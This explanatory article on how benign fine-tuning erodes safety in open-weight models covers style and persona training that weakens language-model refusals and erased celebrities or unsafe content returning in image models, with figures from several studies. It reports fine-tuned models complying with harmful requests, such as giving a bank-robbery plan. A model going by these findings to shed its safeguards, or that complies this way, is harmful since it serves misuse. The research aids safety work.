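# Why fine-tuning for style or personalization weakens a model's safety training

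## How the same training step teaches a refusal, a style or a face

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Some write text, and others generate images from a written description. Many come with safety tuning, which is further training or direct editing of the parameters meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or stop producing certain content, such as nudity or imitations of a living artist. People who download a model often customize it by training it again for their own purposes, such as drafting documents in a law firm's house style or making pictures of a particular dog. This customization is called benign fine-tuning when the data contain nothing harmful and the user doesn't intend to weaken a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that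 even benign fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Most safety tuning is fine-tuning, and so is most customization. A common explanation for why customization weakens safety training is that both make the same kind of small changes to the same model parameters, so the later changes may unintentionally undo the earlier ones. This explanation combines several claims, some much better supported than others, and separating them takes a little of the mathematics of training.

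### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are the parameters, or weights, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To train it, a developer needs a loss: a single number that measures how far the output lies from a target. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves the weights the other way:

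$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498. The step changes every trainable weight at once, and the calculation then repeats on the next batch of examples. Most developers use a refinement such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step based on its recent gradients.

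The gradient in this step depends only on the examples in the batch, so behaviours that those examples don't exercise have no effect on the update. But the same weights process every prompt, so training on a poem about snacks also changes, by some amount, how the model processes a request for a nerve agent. The formula alone doesn't determine the size or direction of that change.

Developers repeat this step many times in two phases. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning follows, with much less data and smaller steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later phase, says the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning is usually one to two orders of magnitude lower than for pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open language model, the peak rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in fine-tuning.

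### Refusals and writing styles

Supervised fine-tuning works from pairs, a prompt $x$ and the response $y$ that the model ought to give. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write out the objective in *LoRA*; with the sign turned round, so that lower is better, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The fine-tuning loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct token in the response, given everything before it. Pretraining uses the same formula. The main difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they ask.

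To teach a refusal, a developer pairs a harmful request with a sentence such as "I can't help with that." If the model at first gives the opening word of that sentence a probability of 1 percent, that word adds about 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90 percent, it adds about 0.1. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, this increase lowers the total probability of other openings, including those that lead into a helpful answer.

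A user can teach a style with the same loss formula that teaches refusals, by changing the training pairs. For *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues took 1,000 everyday instructions, stripped each to its core intent, and added a phrase such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to" before or after it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote the responses, and the researchers removed any that touched on safety. They trained on the data twice in batches of 128, which took about sixteen gradient steps.

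Developers of chat models usually add preference training, which works from comparisons. For each prompt there are two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. In the classic version a separate network, the reward model, gives each response a score $r$, and its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and takes gradient steps on the pairs themselves. Either way, a safety pair might set a refusal against a compliant answer to the same harmful request, so the model gets a signal about what to avoid as well as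 what to imitate. Lambert holds that preference training generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning does, which might make a refusal learned this way broader. It still ends up as a change to the weights, made by gradient steps.

### Teaching an image model one dog

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, developers take a picture with a caption, add a known quantity of noise, and have the network estimate the noise. Models such as Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-weight family, do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a second network turns back into pixels at the end. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TARA*, give the loss in its usual form:

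$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

The noise the developers added is $\epsilon$, the network's estimate of it is $\epsilon_\theta$, the noisy compressed picture at noise level $t$ is $z_t$, and the caption in numerical form is $c$. The loss is the squared distance between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

The caption enters the calculation mainly through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each word of the caption into a vector. One weight matrix, $W_k$, converts that vector into a "key", and another, $W_v$, converts it into a "value". Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a "query", and the better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value flows into the region. This is how the word "dog" shapes the part of the picture where the dog is. One method of safety tuning edits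 these two matrices directly, and many customizations alter them too.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *DreamBooth* how to teach a text-to-image model a new subject from three to five photographs. The user captions each photograph with a rare word and an ordinary noun, such as "a xlo dog", and continues training the model with the denoising loss. After about 1,000 steps, which take five minutes on one high-end graphics chip, the prompt "a xlo dog in the snow" produces an image of that dog in the snow. The same method works for a person's face.

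Ruiz and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the model slowly lost the ability to draw other members of the subject's class, so the prompt "a dog" increasingly produced the particular dog in the training photos. To prevent this, they added a second term to the loss. Before training, the original model draws around a thousand pictures of "a dog", and the second term trains the new model to keep denoising those correctly too. This is effective, but it protects only the class that the user names.

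Set beside one another, the three lessons look like this:

| What the model learns | Training example | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | A harmful request with a polite refusal | Improbability of the refusal's tokens |
| A writing style | An everyday instruction with an answer in that style | Improbability of the answer's tokens |
| A subject or a face | Three to five pictures captioned with a rare word | Squared error in the estimate of the noise |

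The update rule is the same in every row.

### Small updates that travel as files

Few customizers retrain every weight of a large model, since that takes a great deal of memory and produces a new file as big as the original. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced. They leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learn a separate update, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

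$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank, $r$, can be very small. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 wide, so one square attention matrix holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 update to it needs 4 × 12,288 numbers for each of $B$ and $A$, or 98,304 in total, which is less than 0.1 percent of the full matrix. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe training under 1 percent of a model's parameters as typical for methods of this kind.

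$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the model that the developer released, safeguards included. When training ends, the user can keep $B$ and $A$ as a small file, called a LoRA adapter, or permanently add their product to $W_0$. While the adapter remains a separate file, the user can recover the released model by subtracting $BA$. With the adapter in place, every input to that matrix is multiplied by the sum $W_0 + BA$, which combines the effects of safety tuning and of training on the user's dog in the same numbers.

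Image models use the same kind of adapter. Peng and colleagues describe the common combination of DreamBooth with LoRA, which adds adapters to all the linear layers of the denoising network, including the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and trains them on the ordinary denoising loss.

### Erasing a concept

Image models have no natural way to refuse a request in words. Their developers can instead try concept erasure, which means changing the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen object, person, style or kind of content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), that requires only the name of the concept and no pictures.

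ESD borrows a trick that image models already use to follow prompts closely. At each step of drawing, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates is, roughly, the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the software exaggerates that pull to get a more faithful result. ESD reverses it. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies both estimates, and the method combines them into a target:

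$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big)$$

The first term is the estimate without a prompt. The bracket is the change that the concept $c$ makes to that estimate. The minus sign reverses this change, and $\eta$ sets its strength. When $\eta$ is 1, the target is as far from the promptless estimate as the concept's own estimate is, but in the opposite direction. A second copy of the model then trains until its estimate for the concept matches the target. After training, a request for the erased painter's style steers the picture away from that style.

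The choice of which weights to train depends on the concept being removed. For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues adjust only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), which ties the effect to the artist's name and leaves similar styles largely unaffected. For nudity they adjust the other layers (ESD-u), because a model can draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Both variants train for 1,000 steps, one example at a time, at a learning rate of 0.00001. DreamBooth's recipe for Stable Diffusion also takes about 1,000 steps, at half the learning rate. Both methods minimize a squared error in estimated noise and differ only in the target. DreamBooth uses the real noise added to a user's photographs, while ESD uses a target computed to steer the model away from the concept. Newer image models predict a velocity, the direction in which the picture should move, instead of noise.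 The ESD loss can be adapted to velocity predictions, as in one of the existing methods that *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes as a baseline.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, reaches a similar end without any gradient descent. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, work directly on the key and value matrices of cross-attention. They list the concepts to edit, $E$, and the concepts to preserve, $P$, and look for the new matrix $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

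$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

Each $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to edit, and $v_i^*$ is the output it should produce after the edit. To erase an artist, UCE sets $v_i^*$ to the old matrix's output for the word "art"; to tone down nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt. The second sum penalizes changes to the outputs for concepts to be preserved. The expression is an ordinary least-squares problem, so UCE can compute the exact minimum from a formula in less than a minute, with no learning rate or training steps. It changes the same part of the model as ESD-x.

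Some methods mix the two approaches. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes one called MACE, which trains a LoRA adapter for each unwanted concept and fuses the adapters with a closed-form calculation, for up to 100 concepts at once. The safeguard is therefore built from the same kind of adapter that people use to customize a model.

### Safeguards that sit outside the weights

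A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add filters that check the user's prompt or the model's output. Companies that run a model on their own servers rely heavily on such filters. The filters offer little protection for an open-weight model, because the person who runs the model also runs the filter. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a checker that replaced unsafe pictures with black ones, and anyone with the public code could switch it off. Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable.

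If the developer of an open-weight model wants a safeguard to travel with the model, it has to be in the same weights that customization changes. A user who fine-tunes the model for style may keep a separate filter running, and that filter will still work however the weights have changed. The safety erosion discussed here is in what the model itself will produce.

### The claim in four premises

The explanation sketched at the start now breaks down into four premises:

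1. Developers teach safety through small updates late in training.
2. Those updates suppress an ability and do not remove it.
3. Later fine-tuning reaches the same weights on which the safeguard depends.
4. Nothing in the loss of that later fine-tuning rewards keeping the safeguard.

The first premise nearly describes how concept erasure works, since the method adds only a thousand training steps, or a minute of linear algebra, to an enormous pretraining run. For language models the premise is more disputable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and according to a well-known conjecture, the superficial alignment hypothesis, later training mainly teaches a model which format and style to use. Lambert thinks the conjecture is wrong as a general account and points to the growing share of computation that goes into later training,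 notably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Even so, DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made this approach popular, used only about 5 percent of its computation on that phase. The premise also requires only the part of training that teaches refusal to be small, and using more computation to teach mathematics by reinforcement learning would not make that part larger.

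Premise 2 depends on the distinction between suppression and removal. Suppression stops an ability from showing while leaving it in the weights; removal makes the ability as hard to regain as it would be to learn from scratch. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues claimed removal, describing the erasure as permanent and impossible to circumvent even for a user with access to the weights. The design of the methods gives some reason to doubt this, though not proof. UCE and ESD-x change how the model interprets a name and leave most of the image-generating layers alone. ESD-u changes more of those layers, but its loss depends only on the model's output, so it doesn't measure what remains in the weights. The premise matters a great deal to the argument. Harmless data don't teach the forbidden subject, so if an ability returns after training on them, some of it must have remained in the weights.

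In its weak reading, the third premise says that customization and safety tuning alter the same matrices. This is often true, since DreamBooth trains every layer and the adapters that Peng and colleagues describe modify the same key and value matrices that UCE rewrites. But two updates can alter the same matrix and hardly affect each other. An adapter changes a layer's output for an input $x$ by $BAx$, which is zero whenever $Ax$ is zero. In the GPT-3 example, a rank-4 adapter has no effect along 12,284 of the 12,288 input dimensions. Unless the inputs that trigger a refusal have a sizeable component in the remaining four, that layer will treat them almost as before. In its strong reading, the premise says that a user's update acts along the particular directions that carry the safeguard. This is the most demanding of the four premises, and it needs measurement because it does not follow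 from the mechanics.

Premise 4 holds almost by definition. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image-model safeguards, defines benign fine-tuning as training with a standard supervised objective on data without harmful content. Such a loss has no term for how the model responds to a harmful prompt. DreamBooth's extra term doesn't add one, since it preserves the model's ability to generate ordinary dogs. A user could add one deliberately by mixing refusals into the training data, which should slow or stop the erosion if the explanation is right. But the lack of a reward for keeping a safeguard doesn't by itself weaken the safeguard. Refusals would survive if the updates happened not to affect them, so the damage has to come through premise 3.

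## What benign fine-tuning does to refusals in language models

Nearly all later work on this question builds on the experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, trains a model to follow instructions about pictures, and the researchers used it to connect Llama-2 to an image encoder. They made one pass through each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

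They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored every response from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The share of responses that scored 5 served as the harmful compliance rate, which measures how often a model answers harmful test requests instead of refusing. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even when no one is attacking the model.

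The rate of harmful responses rose in every case. Training on Alpaca raised it from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent, respectively, and LLaVA-Instruct raised it from zero to 18.8 percent for Llama-2. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80 percent for Llama-2, so the increase from Alpaca was between a fifth and a third as large. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, perhaps because the original safety training covered those categories less thoroughly.

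### The effect in newer models

More recent models show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the runs trained a LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the versions. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After the Alpaca run, it began its answer with a numbered plan, but it still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

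That contrast held fairly generally. With adapters on the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. The rate rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions mostly moved it by only a few points, except on OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. So fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusals, and a general instruction-following dataset is much riskier than a narrow task.

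The starting model matters as well. Qwen3-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent in the runs that weakened it. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3 percent of the requests before customization, and one customized version complied with 91.7 percent. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of two models instead of an adapter, training on the instruction datasets raised compliance to between 41 and 84 percent.

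### When the request matches the trained style

The experiments with Alpaca and Dolly don't isolate the effect of style, because those datasets mix many subjects and formats. Xiao and colleagues separated style from content in the harmful requests that researchers use as tests. They had GPT-4o cut each request down to the phrase that carries the harmful intent, using only words from the original, and treated the rest as style. For example, "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" splits into "create a list of" and "chemical warfare agents". Mistral-Nemo, an open-weight chat model, refused the bare phrase but complied with the full request. Across 2,134 requests, 32 of 36 chat models complied more often with the full version. Some of this gap may have little to do with style, because a bare noun phrase is also a vaguer request, but the gap persisted in a separate experiment with synthetic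 style phrases.

The fine-tuning experiments avoid that difficulty by tracking responses to the same styled requests during training. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the list and poem instructions described earlier, and on instructions with their original, varied wording. They then tested each copy on harmful requests in six forms: original, bare, and with the list or poem phrase before or after. Compliance rose in every combination, most sharply where the test style matched the training style. Whether the phrase came first or last made little difference. Mixing in more of the same instructions without any style phrase removed much of the extra rise, which suggests that the repeated style caused it.

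The training loss is a plausible cause. Training on prompts like "Create a list to" makes a list a more probable response to prompts of that form, which leaves less probability for the opening words of a refusal. This can't fully explain the effect, because training on lists also weakened refusals of requests in other styles. Training on varied wording weakened refusals the least overall.

For a second set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 instructions in each of six styles and tested them on harmful requests in the same style. The changes in harmful compliance, in percentage points, were:

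| Trained and tested style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The law firm that wants drafts in its house style is most at risk here. The one negative figure is not very reassuring, because the original Qwen model already complied with more than half of the harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English. Xiao and colleagues propose a defence, SafeStyle, which mixes a few refusals written in the trained style into the fine-tuning data.

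### Training a model to play a character

Fine-tuning a model to adopt a persona can weaken its refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for 95 characters using RoleBench, a role-playing dataset. The average refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, fell from 98.5 to 74.8 percent. One of the models justified a harmful action in the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*.

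Refusals fell much less in some models than in others. Across ten of the characters, with all weights trained, AdvBench refusals fell from 98.5 to 76.4 percent for Llama-3-8B, from 99.0 to 88.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.4 to 93.1 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

The differences between characters were larger still. After training, the version that played Queen Catherine refused 94 percent of harmful requests, and the Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9 percent. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent, and Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5 percent. It's debatable whether a villain's lines count as benign data. Zhao and colleagues found that the Gaston examples their method had flagged as risky were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. A model that learns to talk like Gaston also learns some of his attitudes,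 and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The milder characters therefore better show what a persona does by itself, and their refusal rates fell only modestly.

Many people share these characters. A model tuned to one user's messages and preferences might behave differently, depending on what those messages contain.

### Why findings range from slight loss to collapse

Several teams have fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca or a cleaned version of it, and their results differ widely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found almost no change, while Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a collapse after 100 examples.

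| Team | Training | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 examples, 300 steps | Mean harm score of 1.13 out of 5, from 1.01 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52,000 examples with answers by GPT-4o, all weights | Up 4.8 points |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 examples, LoRA | 34 to 59 percent, from 0.7 (range includes Dolly and Code-Alpaca) |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 percent, from 6.2 |
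| Guo and colleagues | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 percent, from 6.2 |

Some of the spread comes from how compliance is measured. The simplest method searches each response for stock phrases such as "I can't" and counts everything else as compliance. A graded judge, usually another language model, rates how harmful the response is. The two methods can give very different results. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 94 percent of responses contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this happens. A test prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy and a fine-tuned Mistral model with a string of abuse, and the automatic evaluator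 marked both as compliance.

Judges also make mistakes when fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained small models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of those letters unsafe. Lost ability can also be mistaken for safety. Zhao and colleagues found that role-play training made two of their three models slightly more resistant to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They attribute this to the models becoming worse at reading requests hidden in ciphers or code.

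Measurement doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A mean of 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 means at most about 3 percent of responses scored 5. Wang and colleagues' model was still refusing nearly everything on that test, while Guo and colleagues' model wasn't. The last two rows of the table suggest that the training itself matters, since both runs used only 100 Alpaca examples. The outcome depended on whether the researchers trained an adapter or every weight, each with its own learning rate and batch size.

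Safety training that researchers added themselves, which may be weaker than a large developer's, can't explain the dramatic results, because released models also lost much of their tendency to refuse. Guo and colleagues tested the released Llama and Qwen models alongside versions to which they had added refusal training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the model complied with none of the test requests. After all weights were trained on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Llama complied with 75.4 percent of requests, and the two modified versions with 85.7 and 59.6 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 63.6, 72.4 and 67.5 percent.

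Results can differ when a company fine-tunes models on its own servers. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service in 2025, and its harmfulness score fell. They infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service; a safety evaluation appeared in the service's log. The result is good for customers, but it shows little about how the same data would affect the model's weights without those safeguards.

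The effect of training length depends on what the model is learning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about where they had started, and only the smallest model was worse on average. The final version usually had the best task accuracy, so it is the one a user would keep. When Fraser and colleagues trained models on general instructions, harmfulness either kept rising over five passes or stayed at its raised level. Refusals can weaken early in training. Among one set of Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance rose by 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps and by 22 points overall.

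The measured effect of fine-tuning may depend as much on the prompt used in testing as on the model's weights. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate before any fine-tuning ranged from zero to 5.5 percent, depending only on the system prompt. Xiao and colleagues added a safety instruction at the time of use to models that had been fine-tuned on Dolly without one. This cut the rise in compliance from 41.6 to 11.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and eliminated a rise of 33.8 points for Gemma-3-12B, but it increased the rise for Qwen2.5-3B from 29.5 to 37.6 points.

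Finally, the results depend partly on chance. Cao and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Otherwise identical runs differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Many papers report only one run per setting, and a difference of a few points between two such runs means very little.

### Emergent misalignment and ordinary forgetting

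Two other effects of fine-tuning are easy to confuse with this erosion. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. As Fraser and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to produce insecure code and found that it became misaligned on queries unrelated to code. Benign fine-tuning, by contrast, uses harmless examples and weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests. A refusal test can't detect emergent misalignment because it doesn't measure how the model responds to innocent questions. A model trained to speak as a villain such as Freddy Krueger may have lost some refusals, acquired a nastier character, or both, and Zhao and colleagues' refusal rates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

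Ordinary forgetting is harder to rule out. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, and Qi and colleagues suggested this as one possible cause of weaker refusals. If forgetting were the only cause, other skills should decline about as much.

In the most extreme experiments, other skills suffer too. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28 percent. Such a model's failure to refuse is one symptom of a general breakdown, and a user would probably not keep it.

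The adapter runs are more informative because general forgetting describes them poorly. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the same Llama model's MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 65.3 percent and its reading comprehension improved slightly, but its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2 to 44.8 percent. This case is more worrying because such a model would pass a user's quality checks.

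Academic knowledge may withstand fine-tuning better than refusals simply because models learn it earlier, during pretraining. Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on facts from news articles and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the news facts rose from 32.1 to 39.4 after the first stage and fell only to 37.9 after the second. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8, below where it began. The Qwen result suggests that refusals are unusually fragile even among recently learned things, but the Llama result doesn't support that conclusion.

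Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written, and trained the model on those. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass on the Dolly questions. The training procedure therefore does little harm on its own, and the damage depends on how far the new answers pull the model from the ones it would have given.

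The most direct evidence on forgetting comes from the models' internal activations. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 versions, including the Ministral model that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the separation shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, against 87 percent in the others.

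The weakened models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while the models wrote their answers. On harmful requests from sources that the probe was not trained on, the separation at the end of the request shrank somewhat, to 84 percent. A probe shows only that information is present, and a model may not use it.

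## Erased concepts that return in image models

After a developer erases a person, a character or a kind of content from an image model, the erased concept can return when a user fine-tunes the model on something else. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues named this effect concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024, revised 2025). The term covers only cases where the later training was not meant to restore the concept.

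### A hundred erased celebrities

In their largest test, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including George Takei and Kristen Stewart. In most cases they trained a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps. They then prompted the model for portraits of the people they had erased.

The Giphy Celebrity Detector, a classifier that names the most likely person in a picture, scored the portraits. The score is the share of pictures in which the detector's top guess is the person in the prompt. The detector is right more than 99 percent of the time on pictures from the unmodified model, so a score of 95 percent means the erasure is almost completely undone.

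They repeated the experiment with seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE. Two others, SDD and EraseDiff, work like ESD by training the model until a prompt for the concept has roughly the same effect as no prompt. SalUn and Scissorhands find the weights that matter most for the concept and train only those.

Three further tests covered the character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The figures below are the percentage of pictures that showed the erased content before and after the later fine-tuning.

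| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not usable |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
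| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The first number in each pair matters as much as the second because it shows how much the method had erased before fine-tuning. EraseDiff had removed every recognizable celebrity, and more than two thirds of the portraits were recognizable again after training on ten other people. SDD had left over half of the portraits recognizable, so there was less to bring back. UCE's small change on unsafe content is misleading for the same reason. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose test prompts that a classifier had rated as producing inappropriate pictures at least 70 percent of the time. UCE's 64.9 percent therefore means that it had barely erased anything, so fine-tuning had little to undo.

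Pictures of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred others look like, so the erased faces must have remained in the weights. This is hard to reconcile with the ESD paper's claim that its method erases concepts permanently.

Erased concepts began to return after little fine-tuning. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning made 12 percent of the portraits recognizable. Erasing more concepts at once made ESD much more fragile but had no such effect on the other six methods.

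On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only ESD, SDD and UCE. The celebrity figures were similar, with ESD rising from 29.1 to 92.9 percent and UCE from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Unsafe content returned even more sharply after ESD, from 15.5 to 78.0 percent, while Iron Man did not return.

### Erased objects that appear uninvited

In a few cases, the erased object appeared when the prompt named something else. For example, after the erasure method MACE had removed cars from a model and the model was trained further, the prompt "a photo of an airplane" produced a car. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental concept resurgence.

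The researchers counted how often a prompt for an ordinary object produced an erased one after fine-tuning but not before. The rate was below 1 percent of 2,000 prompts for every erasure method. SDD had the highest rate, at 0.77 percent, and EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn had none. The rate seems to have little to do with how strongly a concept returns when someone asks for it, since EraseDiff's erased objects came back almost completely when requested. Though rare, these cases matter for anyone who relies on checking prompts, because nothing in the prompt would indicate that an erased object might appear.

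### How unrelated the new data are

The abstract of *Unstable Unlearning* calls the later training images "seemingly unrelated". The celebrity test used pictures of other celebrities, and the Iron Man test used pictures of other fictional characters, such as Gandalf and Shaggy. For unsafe content, the team used prompts that the classifier had never flagged, taken from the same collection. None of this data is harmful, and a user could easily train on something similar. But training a model to match names to famous faces might well strengthen the link between names and faces in general, including the erased ones.

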